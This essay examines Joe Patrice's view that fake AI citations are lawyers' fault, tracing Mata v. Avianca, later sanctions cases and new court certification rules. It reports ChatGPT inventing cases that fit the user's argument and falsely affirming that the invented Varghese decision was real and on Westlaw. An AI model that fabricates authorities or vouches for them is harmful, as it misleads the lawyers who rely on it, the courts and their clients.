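# Joe Patrice's argument that fake AI citations are a failure by lawyers

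## The first ChatGPT citation case and the duties it tested

Since 2023, judges have repeatedly caught lawyers citing court decisions that do not exist. Typically, a lawyer asked an AI chatbot for supporting cases and cited the ones it invented without looking them up. False output that an AI model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. In a court filing, a hallucination can be an invented case, a false quotation or a misdescribed ruling.

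Joe Patrice has argued since May 2023 that fake AI citations are the fault of the lawyers who did not read what they cited. Patrice is a former practicing lawyer. According to the author note under his article in Above the Law (2023), he is a senior editor of that legal news site and co-host of the podcast Thinking Like a Lawyer. He first made the argument when commenting on *Mata v. Avianca*, which *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) calls the first federal case to deal with AI hallucinations in a filing.

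### What a citation does, and how a model invents one

American judges must follow precedent from the courts above them and give weight to rulings from other courts, so a lawyer's brief (the written argument) backs each legal claim with a citation. The citation "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", for example, refers to volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, at page 1339, where a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit should begin.

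The lawyer who writes the brief is supposed to check it first. In larger firms, a junior lawyer or paralegal then cite-checks it, which means opening every authority to confirm that it exists, says what the brief quotes and is still good law. The lawyer who signs the brief is responsible for the result. Opposing counsel and the judge's clerks usually check the citations last, and someone has to pay for their time.

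A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far, based on patterns in its training data. Unless it is connected to a search tool, it doesn't check any record of decided cases. Judicial opinions are also unusually easy to imitate because they share standard features, such as two party names, a volume number, a panel of judges and stock phrases. For a famous case, the most likely continuation is often the correct citation, but on an obscure point with few or no real cases, it may be text that only looks like a real citation. When a user asks for cases that reach a certain result, the model is likely to produce a case with that result, so invented cases tend to fit the user's argument well.

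### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the suit to federal court because a treaty, the Montreal Convention, governs injury claims from international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz of Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, was not admitted to practice in that court. So Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, became the lawyer of record and signed the papers while Schwartz kept doing the work. Judge P. Kevin Castel set out what happened next almost day by day in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

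In January 2023 Avianca asked Castel to dismiss the claim because Mata had sued after the Convention's two-year limit. Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. Bankruptcy law automatically halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company, but it was an open question whether the halt also pauses the treaty's time limit. By his own side's account, Schwartz was completely unfamiliar with the subject. His firm didn't subscribe to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two big legal databases, and its cheaper service, Fastcase, gave him only limited access to federal cases. So he tried ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family and thought was "like a super search engine".

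Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit, and got general statements with no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings in federal cases, and for more cases. Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up." In the prompts Castel quotes from this research, Schwartz asked only for support and never whether courts had ruled the other way. The result that seemed most useful was *Varghese*, an apparent appeals court ruling on the exact point he needed.

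LoDuca signed the filing on March 1 under penalty of perjury. He had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not locate most of the cases, and named seven of them. LoDuca passed the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but told himself that ChatGPT must be finding the cases somewhere, perhaps among unpublished decisions, and neither lawyer withdrew the filing.

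Castel also searched for the cases and could not find several of them. In April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with eight of the nine decisions attached. The affidavit conceded that some texts might be incomplete and attributed them to an unnamed "online database".

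Castel found that ChatGPT generated six of the decisions, that Schwartz had no full text of any of them when he wrote the March filing, and that he still attached only excerpts in April. These findings are narrower than the popular belief that the lawyers had gone back to ChatGPT and had it write the missing opinions. A post to that effect was circulating by May 26, and Willison (2023) quoted it in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*.

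Schwartz did ask ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it output that the case was real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis. It is less clear when he asked. In his May 25 affidavit, he implied that this assurance had misled him before he filed. On June 6 he swore that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected the answer was worthless. Castel held the contradiction against him. On either version, asking could not verify the case, because it only produced more plausible-sounding text from the same model. Schwartz also knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision. He had looked for *Varghese* himself and could not find it.

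Exposing the fake didn't take any technical skill either. The supposed opinion starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese, becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight from Bangkok, switches from one kind of bankruptcy to another without explanation, and breaks off before reaching a conclusion. Its citation leads to a page in an unrelated decision by a different appeals court.

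On May 4 Castel issued an order to show cause, which requires a lawyer to explain why he should not be sanctioned. On May 25 Schwartz admitted for the first time that the cases had come from ChatGPT. At the hearing on June 8 Castel read parts of one of the fake cases aloud. "It never dawned on me that this was a bogus case," LoDuca said, as Fortune (2023) reported. Ronald Minkoff, the firm's lawyer, argued that Schwartz had been careless but had not acted in bad faith. He said Schwartz had thought he was using an ordinary search engine but was "playing with live ammo".

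Two weeks later Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, LoDuca and the firm, jointly. He also made them send letters enclosing his order to Mata and to every judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion.

### What the judge punished

Castel opened by saying that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool", and listed such tools with junior lawyers, law students, encyclopedias and databases as help that good lawyers use. He punished the lawyers because they "abandoned their responsibilities" as gatekeepers and then stood by the fakes after others had challenged them, not because they had used ChatGPT.

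The second fault did a good deal of the legal work. Avianca had not asked for sanctions; Castel raised them himself, and in that situation the appeals court above him requires a finding of subjective bad faith. Roughly, the lawyer must have known the truth or deliberately avoided learning it. (Had Avianca made the request, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the filing, and after that an unreasonable filing would have been enough.)

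Castel therefore had to judge the two men separately. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing the March filing without any inquiry, knowing that Schwartz was working outside his field. A poor check might have been merely unreasonable. Schwartz's violation was his April affidavit, which did not disclose that he had failed to find *Varghese*. Castel was almost mild about the research itself, writing, "Poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable." He added that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's reply or his April orders.

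*Mata* gives Patrice's view solid support, though a little less than its reputation suggests. LoDuca is the clearer example, because he did none of the research, with ChatGPT or otherwise, and broke the rule by trusting a colleague. Schwartz was sanctioned at least as much for concealment as for failing to read the cases. According to an often overlooked footnote in the order, the filing also cited some real cases, but except for one case and part of another, they did not support the points for which Schwartz cited them.

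### The duties

Castel sanctioned the lawyers under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs or files a paper in a federal civil case certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the paper's legal claims. A fake opinion is not existing law. A lawyer also breaks the rule by continuing to rely on a filed paper after learning that it is wrong.

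Professional discipline is a separate matter, governed by each state's rules. The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organization, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which are binding only where a state has adopted its own version. Four of the duties in them are relevant to fake citations. Competence (Rule 1.1) means having the knowledge, thoroughness and preparation that the matter needs, and since 2012 the official comment has extended it to understanding the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Diligence (Rule 1.3) means working with reasonable care and promptness. The duty of candor (Rule 3.3) forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement to a court or leave one uncorrected. Because of the word "knowingly", a lawyer fooled by a chatbot may not break this rule when filing, but will break it by staying silent after learning that the citations are fake.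 The duty to supervise (Rules 5.1 and 5.3) requires lawyers with authority over others to make reasonable efforts to ensure that subordinate lawyers, non-lawyer staff and outside help meet the profession's standards.

In July 2024 the association's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory. Under the opinion, lawyers need not become AI experts but must reasonably understand what the tool they use can and cannot do. How much they must check the output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a program on a sample of contracts may not have to reread every contract it summarizes. The committee made no such exception for court papers, where lawyers must review the output, including citations, and correct errors before filing. It also told managers to set clear policies on AI use and to train the people they manage.

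### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Rule 11 does not mention AI, and judges and lawyers have disagreed for years about whether it should. In 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit dropped a planned AI rule after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough, according to *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that draws on Reuters. Other courts went ahead with AI rules as cases of fake citations multiplied.

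Some courts require disclosure. Since September 2025, lawyers in the Northern District of Texas have had to state on a brief's first page that they used generative AI, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025). On May 28, the Florida Supreme Court (2026) instead amended its rules so that, from June 15, the signer of any filing must certify that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", whatever tool produced them. It also eliminated local orders on disclosing AI use (Jones Day, *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification*, 2026). The certification requirement also applies to people without lawyers (LawNext, *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule*, 2026). New York's state courts likewise require no special disclosure and hold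 lawyers fully responsible for checking, according to Lee's *New York Judges Get Fresh Guidance on AI-Generated Errors in Court Papers* (2026).

The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026) added a paragraph to the state's conduct rules under which a lawyer's responsibilities stay the same no matter how large a part technology plays in the work. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add to the duty of candor an express obligation to verify that cited authorities exist. The proposals went to a second round of public comment in June.

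In November 2026, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, in Denver, adopted the strictest federal rule so far on AI use in filings. From January 1, 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves who use AI on a filing must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation in it. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, lists possible penalties ranging from striking the document to dismissing the appeal. InternetUA noted that when the court proposed the rule in September, its clerk conceded that lawyers already had to check their filings, but some still did not.

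The day after Florida acted, Patricia Barksdale (2026), a federal judge there, asked the federal rules committee in *Rules Suggestion* to add a similar certification to Rule 11. The committee was due to consider the request in October, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations*. Its adoption looks doubtful, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the judiciary's wider AI project as close to being shelved.

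Most of these texts add little to the duty lawyers already owed the court in March 2023. They spell it out, extend it to people without lawyers, or make it easier to enforce. Their drafters evidently thought people were not heeding the old wording.

### The press reaction

The case reached the public in late May 2023, before the hearing, as a story about ChatGPT. The New York Times headline was "Here's What Happens When Your Lawyer Uses ChatGPT." The article's opening, reprinted in Lat (2023), *Judicial Notice (05.27.23)*, builds up to the fact that nobody could find the decisions, then gives ChatGPT as the reason. After the hearing, the Times published Weiser and Schweber (2023), *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*, with a summary line that repeated Schwartz's plea that he "did not comprehend" how the chatbot could lead him astray.

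The post that Willison quoted blamed the lawyers rather than the software. But Patrice thought that the media and social media had spent the weekend "ripping ChatGPT", and he answered in Above the Law that the case was "a simple lawyering story".

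## Patrice's case against the lawyers

Patrice made his argument twice before Castel's hearing. The Above the Law article came out in late May 2023, under a headline that ended "Stop Blaming ChatGPT For This Bad Brief". On June 7, the day before the hearing, Patrice and Williams (2023) discussed the case on Thinking Like a Lawyer. Chris Williams, the co-host, is an assistant editor at the site. Patrice was talking to other lawyers, with a good deal of joking and swearing, and never laid the argument out in steps. Put in order, it goes like this:

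1. A lawyer has to read every case that he or she cites to a court.
2. The lawyer has to do so whether the search that produced the case worked well or badly.
3. Reading the cases in *Mata*, or just trying to, would have exposed the fakes.
4. Therefore the fault lies with the lawyers who did not read, and it makes no difference that the fakes came from ChatGPT.

Few lawyers would dispute that they should read what they cite, and Patrice argued that doing so takes little work. He said on the podcast that a brief cites perhaps ten or fifteen cases and that reading them is "basic low-level lawyering work". Judges have since held lawyers responsible for every citation. When a lawyer told a New York appeals court that about 90% of his citations were accurate, Fisher (2026), in *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier*, called that "simply unacceptable".

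The second step matters most. Schwartz's excuse was that he hadn't known ChatGPT's output could be false, and Patrice replied that "you still have to read the frickin' opinions". Even with plain Westlaw and Lexis searches, he wrote, a lawyer's first attempt rarely turned up the right case, so the lawyer had to read the results to find the useful ones. If every case that ChatGPT gave Schwartz had been real, he would still have needed to read them to learn what each court had decided and on what facts. Castel's footnote about the real cases in the filing, most of which did not support Schwartz's points, suggests that Schwartz would have failed at this too.

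The third step is true almost by definition when the case is invented, because there is no opinion to open. Schwartz looked for *Varghese*, couldn't find it, and went ahead anyway. The step is a little weaker when the case is real and the brief misdescribes it, because the lawyer finds an opinion with the right names on it and has to read closely enough to notice that the court held something else.

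Patrice also thought Schwartz should have become suspicious before looking anything up. The filing quoted *Varghese* for more than half a page on the exact combination of issues in Mata's case: a bankrupt airline, the Montreal Convention and a late lawsuit. Lawyers usually have to argue from cases that match only in part. "There's no way this has come up exactly like this before," Patrice said on the podcast. Similarly, the lawyer in *LeTennier* cited a nonexistent case, *Tishman Realty & Construction Co. v Regan*, that had supposedly "clarified" the subsection his appeal depended on.

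This is good advice, but it is hardest to follow for people who don't know the subject. Someone who knows aviation law would find a page of perfect support odd. Schwartz knew nothing about the subject, had been looking for exactly this case, and was presumably glad to find it.

### The comparisons

Patrice wrote that using ChatGPT's cases without reading them "isn't any different than turning in a brief with red-flagged cases". Legal databases put a red flag on a decision that is no longer good law on at least one point, for instance because a higher court has overruled it. A lawyer who cites such a case misinforms the court even though the opinion is real and quoted correctly. The comparison shows that lawyers already had a duty to check their cases for errors that didn't come from a malfunctioning tool.

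The comparison works less well for harm. The database's flag warns the user, while ChatGPT presented *Varghese* with no warning. An opponent can also look up an overruled case in a minute and point out the problem, but has to search in several places before concluding that a case doesn't exist. Plawker, a lawyer quoted by the New Jersey firm Pashman Stein Walder Hayden, said that citing nonexistent cases is "altogether different" from misstating the holdings of real ones, which he said lawyers had done for decades without consequence. If he is right, Patrice is holding lawyers to a standard that courts had long announced but seldom enforced.

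The other comparison in the 2023 article is to "slapping the first 10 results from a database search into the filing". A database that returns seven useless cases out of ten hasn't failed, because choosing among them is the lawyer's job. But those ten cases would at least exist. An equally lazy lawyer who uses a chatbot is just as much at fault, but the result can be worse because the lawyer risks citing made-up cases rather than irrelevant ones.

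Two years later, Patrice covered *Lacey v. State Farm* in Above the Law's *Law Firms Use Artificial Intelligence To Earn Very Real $31K Sanction!* (2025). Two firms, Ellis George and the much larger K&L Gates, had filed a brief with 27 citations. Nine were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. Patrice wrote that hallucinating is what AI does, and that blaming it is "like blaming a vending machine for not giving you steakhouse dinner".

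The vending machine comparison assumes that lawyers know what to expect from chatbots, since a person is foolish to expect steak from a vending machine only if he knows what vending machines sell. That was a fair assumption by May 2025. Patrice's 2023 argument didn't need it, because Schwartz had to read the cases whatever he believed about ChatGPT.

The Twinkie comparison is also his weakest, because a fake opinion can look real even to a judge, while nobody mistakes a Twinkie for steak. Michael Wilner, a former magistrate judge and the special master in *Lacey*, wrote that he had read the brief and "was persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by its authorities. He discovered that some of them did not exist only after he looked them up. His experience supports Patrice's point that citations need to be checked, but it also shows that the danger is less obvious than Patrice suggests.

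### Chatbots and legal research tools

Patrice has never been against lawyers using AI. On the 2023 podcast he called ChatGPT a "retail facing novelty" that lawyers should not use for briefs, unlike the products that legal technology companies were building on the same kind of model. He expected that the models in those products would still invent cases, but that a prudent company would add checks so that users saw only the real ones. Lawyers would then print out and read those cases, and a task that used to take five or six billable hours would take one.

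Patrice said of the legal products, "Those you can trust," but almost immediately qualified this by saying "you would still want to read the cases because that's basic diligence". He made the same distinction in July 2025, in a conversation about a new run of fake citations (Patrice, Rubino and Williams, 2025). By then he also worried that if only the expensive tools were safe, people who couldn't afford a lawyer would be left with the unsafe ones.

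Patrice tells lawyers to stay away from ChatGPT, so he plainly thinks the choice of tool matters. But if lawyers must read the cases whichever tool they use, that choice has no bearing on who is at fault. His advice makes sense only if some tools give lawyers more false citations than others do, and if lawyers will miss some of them.

### When a person made the errors

If the source of a false citation makes no difference, a court should treat a lawyer the same way whether or not AI was involved. *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group*, which a federal judge in New Jersey decided in 2026, is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Patrice described the case in Above the Law's *It's Not An AI Hallucination*.

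An employee had sued a food company for wrongful termination, and the company asked the court to dismiss the case. The employee's brief in response attributed quotations to the wrong cases and relied on other cases that had been bad law for decades. Both the company's lawyers and Judge Evelyn Padin noticed the errors, which looked like the result of AI use. Padin spent months trying to find out whether AI was involved, first through affidavits, which conflicted, and then through a hearing with witnesses.

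She concluded that nobody had used generative AI. A paralegal had drafted much of the brief, with quotations from courts around the country. An associate who has since left the firm told the paralegal that the brief needed citations from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind New Jersey's federal judges. The paralegal seems to have kept the quotations and swapped in the names of Third Circuit cases. Patrice wrote that humans can "hallucinate too".

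Geoffrey Mott, the lawyer who signed the brief, had reviewed only the first draft. Padin held him responsible "regardless of whether it was a person or a large language model" that made the errors. She ordered him to pay some of the other side's costs and to take two courses on ethics and AI. Mott hadn't used AI, but he was sent on the AI course after saying repeatedly at the hearing that he didn't know the technology. Padin found violations of the conduct rules on competence and oversight but declined to remove Mott from the case, according to *GRSM Team Prevails on Sanctions Motion in New Jersey Wrongful Termination Case*, a notice from Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, the firm that won the ruling.

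No AI was involved, but the lawyer's failure to check was the same and the court still punished him, as Patrice's argument predicts. The comparison is imperfect because the quotations in *Gutierrez* were real and only their sources were false. Mott also made his situation worse when he and the paralegal first blamed the former associate for inserting the bad citations. Padin wrote that Mott might have avoided a monetary penalty by giving a full and accurate account at the start.

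The same rule applied in *LeTennier*, where the lawyer admitted using AI. Joshua Douglass represented a homeowner fighting a foreclosure and cited at least 23 fabricated cases across five filings. More than half of them came after the bank had pointed out the first ones. Fisher wrote that lawyers may use generative AI but must check every document they file, "[as] with the work from a paralegal, intern or another attorney". The court fined Douglass $5,000.

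In *Maldonado v. Professional Animal Retirement Center*, Joseph Maldonado, the imprisoned reality television star known as Joe Exotic, sued an animal sanctuary over its treatment of four tigers he used to own. Judge Holly Brady of the federal court in northern Indiana could not find one of the cases that his lawyer, Roger Roots, cited to show that Maldonado had a right to sue. She did not settle whether AI was involved. Other cases Roots cited were real but did not help his argument. He cited a freedom of information ruling for a point about injury to scientists that appears nowhere in it, and another ruling in which a circus elephant handler had lost on the point at issue.

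Roots blamed a paralegal, who he said had filed the wrong draft during a medical emergency. Brady had trouble believing this because Roots had earlier defended the same draft's extraordinary length. As quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Tiger King Attorney Sanctioned for Filing Complaint with AI Hallucinations* (2026), she wrote that the errors were glaring whether they came from "generative AI or counsel's own sloppiness". She fined Roots $1,500 and referred him to the disciplinary authorities in Rhode Island.

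Patrice could make more of the fact that the lawyer who signs in these cases has often trusted a person rather than a chatbot. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, and Roots, by his own account, relied on a paralegal. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*, an Arizona case from 2025, the signing lawyer had hired a contract attorney to write the brief that contained the false citations and left a junior colleague to supervise. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Another Week, Another AI Hallucination Sanction*, the judge held that nobody can delegate the duty to make sure that a brief they sign has support in law and fact.

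### Laziness, incompetence or dishonesty

Lawyers often discuss fake citations as a question of competence. Patrice more often blames laziness. In 2025 he called them "not a technology problem, but a lawyer laziness problem". In everyday English, "laziness" is the better word, because Schwartz had practiced for decades and knew how to look up a case.

The conduct rules, though, define competence to include thoroughness, and an appeals court has relied on that part of the definition. In *McCarthy v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration*, Chung (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit about Daniel Pallen, a lawyer who had pasted eight AI-generated summaries of agency decisions into a brief. He had got them from someone who was not a lawyer. Seven were full of errors, and the eighth described a decision that did not exist. The government listed the problems in its reply. Pallen read the reply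 but still didn't open the decisions, and he filed a second brief calling the errors "immaterial". He checked only when the court ordered him to produce copies.

Chung held that Pallen had violated the competence rule because he was not thorough. She did not find that he had violated the duty of candor, because it was debatable whether he had "knowingly" said anything false when he had not read the cases. On this reading, lawyers who don't read the cases they cite have some protection from the more serious charge.

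Judge Roth disagreed in a partial dissent. In her view, a lawyer who makes a legal argument must know that it is true or believe so after a reasonably diligent inquiry, and Pallen had made none. She would have punished him more severely than the majority, which issued a reprimand. She also rejected the majority's view that he deserved some leniency because the court had not yet ruled on AI. She wrote that lawyers need no special warning when the standard is already clear. Patrice had said much the same about Schwartz.

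The text of the rule supports the majority, but Roth's reading has better consequences because it gives lawyers no reason to stay ignorant. On either reading, "competence" in Patrice's argument has to mean care more than skill, and even then it leaves out much of what judges punish. Failing to read gets a lawyer into trouble, but what he does next greatly affects how much. Chung wrote that the decision would have been different if Pallen had checked his citations when he received the government's brief and then owned up. Padin and Castel said similar things to the lawyers before them.

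Williams made a different complaint about vocabulary on the July 2025 podcast, arguing that people should stop saying "AI hallucination" because it excuses the lawyer. He said that the lawyer, not the program, is the author of a brief, and that if a lawyer made up a case without AI, people would ask why it wasn't fraud.

Patrice agreed that the lawyer is to blame, but he did not consider the offense fraud. He called failing to check a citation "accelerated laziness", as distinct from deliberately inventing a case to deceive a court, and he considered "lazy" to be "a real insult" in a profession that bills such long hours. He also thought the offense was getting worse with time, because as lawyers hear more about fake citations, failing to check looks less like negligence and more like recklessness. Williams said he preferred "reckless" to "lazy", and Patrice agreed.

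In 2023, Patrice gave a practical reason for ruling out fraud. He said nobody would try it because the other side was certain to look up the cases. That reason is now somewhat weaker. In the same July 2025 episode, he described a Georgia divorce in which a trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's side, that relied on fake cases. The wife's lawyer and the appeals court caught them later. Patrice worried about similar cases in which one party has no lawyer to catch them.

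Williams is also right, though he didn't put it this way, that "hallucination" names a cause, while a judge reading a brief sees only the error. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the term still has no settled taxonomy, and that courts recognize fake cases and fake quotations more easily than misstatements of real rulings. Lawyers made plenty of those misstatements before ChatGPT. "False citation" would cover *Gutierrez*, *Maldonado* and *Mata* without a guess about where the errors came from. Patrice still uses the old word in the title of his Above the Law piece on the tiger case, *Joe Exotic’s Lawyer Runs Afoul Of AI Hallucinations*, although Roots never admitted using AI.

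### Responsibility and cause

Patrice's argument that lawyers are responsible for fake AI citations is very strong. *Gutierrez* comes close to proving it, and judges who disagree about candor or the right penalty still agree that the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its citations.

But Patrice ended his 2023 article with a broader claim, that "the source of the error here lies between the keyboard and the chair", an old computer-support joke meaning that the user is the problem. This is a claim about cause, and his argument doesn't establish it. In *Mata*, fake opinions reached Castel only because both a chatbot invented cases and lawyers did not check them. The law holds the lawyers responsible because they had a duty and ChatGPT did not. That is a good reason to punish them, but it doesn't show that the software contributed nothing.

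Fisher treated the two questions separately in *LeTennier*. She held Douglass fully responsible, but she also described answers that misstate cases in the user's favor as "an inherent product of GenAI" and traced the problem to lawyers and staff who lack training in the technology's dangers. Patrice describes the software similarly. On the 2025 podcast, he said that a chatbot asked for a case with a certain outcome will supply one "even if it has to make it up". When Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, became involved in a filing with fake cases, Patrice predicted that the same thing would happen many times over the coming years. He could hardly have been so confident if he thought the only cause was that lawyers are lazy, since they always had been.

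*Gutierrez* also doesn't show that people and chatbots make such errors equally often. The errors in that case took an unusual chain of events: a misunderstood instruction, a paralegal who chose to put false sources on real quotations, and a lawyer who had stopped reading. A chatbot can produce a worse result in seconds without anyone deciding to falsify anything. A supervising lawyer is equally responsible for a paralegal who produces false citations once in a career and a program that produces them every week, but has many more chances to miss the program's errors.

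The lawyers' own explanations are also inconclusive. In 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, they blame illness, family emergencies, IT trouble, assistants and poor judgment. They offered these excuses to avoid punishment, so some suspicion is warranted. Most of these problems long predate AI, which fits Patrice's view that this is ordinary bad lawyering. But before generative AI, lawyers who were ill or overworked did not generally file briefs full of nonexistent cases.

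A lawyer must read ten pages from a chatbot as carefully as ten pages from a paralegal. Patrice's 2023 argument includes no premise about whether lawyers actually do so.

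## The view that AI makes lawyers check less

Patrice took up that missing premise himself in October 2025, in Above the Law's *Has AI Managed To Make Lawyers Even Dumber?* He recalled that after *Mata* he had defended the technology because the failure was human. But the embarrassments had continued for two years, whether judges were lenient or harsh, and he wondered if it was "time to start hating the game" as well as the player. He suggested that either AI was exposing lawyers who had always been careless, or it had changed the work in a way that made lawyers more careless.

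The second possibility, which rivals his 2023 view, is that giving lawyers a tool that writes the brief for them will make more of them skip the check. Someone can hold this view and still agree that the lawyer who signs is fully responsible. Road engineers reason the same way when drivers keep crashing at a bend. They can accept that every driver was speeding and still conclude that the bend needs work.

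### Speed and the late edit

Patrice borrowed his explanation from Paul Virilio, a French philosopher who wrote about speed. Virilio held that each new technology brings its own kind of accident, as planes brought plane crashes, and Patrice suggested that AI's is the hallucination. Virilio also argued that speeding up an activity changes what it is. A lawyer who spends a week writing a brief reads the cases and works out the argument along the way. If software produces the draft in minutes, the reading becomes a slow chore at the end. Patrice thought lawyers would see it as an obstacle, do it badly, and probably hand it to another bot.

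Patrice worried most about "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps without waiting for a person. A lawyer can work through a five-step task one step at a time, checking the tool's answer, refining the question and checking again before moving on, or can wait until the software has finished all five steps and then try to work out how it got there. Patrice compared the first approach to working on a brief with junior associates every day, and the second to assigning the brief, taking a three-week vacation, and first editing the draft six hours before the deadline.

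This is a better comparison than the vending machine because it explains how a competent lawyer could miss an error. The partner back from vacation doesn't know which points gave the associates trouble or which cases they rejected. But the comparison is more convincing about weak arguments than about fake cases, since six hours is plenty of time to look up fifteen citations. The partner also chose to go on vacation, so under this comparison the lawyer is still responsible, as Patrice argued in 2023.

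### Sullivan & Cromwell

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, became the hardest case for anyone who blames fake citations on lazy lawyers. The firm had filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan concerning Prince Global Holdings, a British Virgin Islands company tied to forced-labor scam compounds in Cambodia. The motion was part of a Chapter 15 case, in which an American court decides whether to recognize a foreign insolvency proceeding. The liquidators needed that recognition to trace billions of dollars in cryptocurrency for the victims.

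Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found false citations in the motion. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, learned of the problem on a Thursday. On Saturday, April 18, he sent Chief Judge Martin Glenn an apology with three single-spaced pages of errors, according to Lat's *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?* Patrice counted roughly 40 corrections in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’*. The errors were in the motion, the petition, two other motions and some declarations, and included wrong volume numbers, wrong page numbers and quotations that were not in the cited cases. The New York Times put the total at around three dozen. The firm said some were clerical errors unrelated to AI, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

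The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules on AI and tracked who had done so. Its office manual told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm also advises OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI. Dietderich wrote that the people who prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy. The firm's general review of citations, which is supposed to catch errors from any source, then missed the false ones.

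Patrice wrote that this was what he meant by AI making lawyers dumber. He said it had been "easy to put all the blame on the human lawyers" in the early days. But as vendors automate more steps, the human joins the work later, which can "subconsciously undermine the editing approach". A lawyer takes "a slightly lighter red pen" to a fully generated document and sooner or later misses something.

The episode gives him only limited support. He acknowledged that nobody outside the firm knew how much of the drafting it had automated. Lat assumed that an associate had made the mistakes, but Dietderich signed the letter alone and blamed no one. Dietderich also admitted in the letter that the review missed errors that people had made by hand. If the reviewers missed those as well as the AI's errors, they may simply have done a poor job, perhaps because the motion was urgent. The episode does show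 that training and a strict manual are not enough.

### What Patrice changed and what he kept

Patrice's April article describes lawyers as "subconsciously" checking less when they use AI. In July 2025 he had called lawyers who didn't check their citations lazy, and meant it as an insult. A lawyer can notice laziness and be ashamed of it, but one who reads a clean draft a little less closely than a messy one may believe he or she is being careful. In October Patrice asked whether AI was making lawyers dumber, and *A Look Back at the 2025 Dumpster Fire*, the podcast's year-end episode, raised the question again (Patrice, Rubino and Williams, 2025). By April his answer was yes, and he called the trouble at Sullivan & Cromwell "a profession problem".

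His remedy hardly changed. He wanted a human, preferably several, to print everything out and go through it line by line with a ruler and a red pen. In Above the Law's podcast episode on the incident, *Kash Patel's Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026), the hosts gave similar advice, saying that AI is valuable but somebody still has to read and verify.

The ruler and the printouts are more useful than another instruction to try harder, which was already in the office manual. A polished draft can make its reader less careful, but a lawyer who tries to print an invented case will find nothing to print. If lawyers open every authority, the softer editing that Patrice describes should let few invented cases through. To explain those cases, the rival view has to be that AI makes lawyers less likely to start the check at all.

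Lighter editing matters more for false quotations and misstated rulings, which are becoming more prominent. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February ruling in which the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes this form. In June the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* and said it is not enough to confirm that the AI's citations are real and "roughly on point" and then "call it a day". The court wrote that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason", in a passage that the law firm Steptoe quotes in its newsletter.

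### Automation bias

Psychologists call the tendency Patrice describes automation bias, which means checking a machine's output less carefully than the task requires. Much of the early research concerned pilots, who sometimes missed a problem because an automated system that usually warned them had failed to alert them. Careful people are prone to it too, because it is usually sensible to trust a system that is nearly always right.

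The habit of checking less gets stronger as the tool gets better. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a brief has fifteen citations and a chatbot invents one in five. About 96% of briefs will then contain at least one fake, and a lawyer who checks will quickly learn to keep checking. If a better tool invents one in 200, only about 7% of briefs will contain a fake. A lawyer could check ten briefs, find nothing, and reasonably start to doubt that checking is worthwhile. Fewer fakes will reach the judge overall with the better tool unless lawyers check far less, but each fake it invents is more likely to get through.

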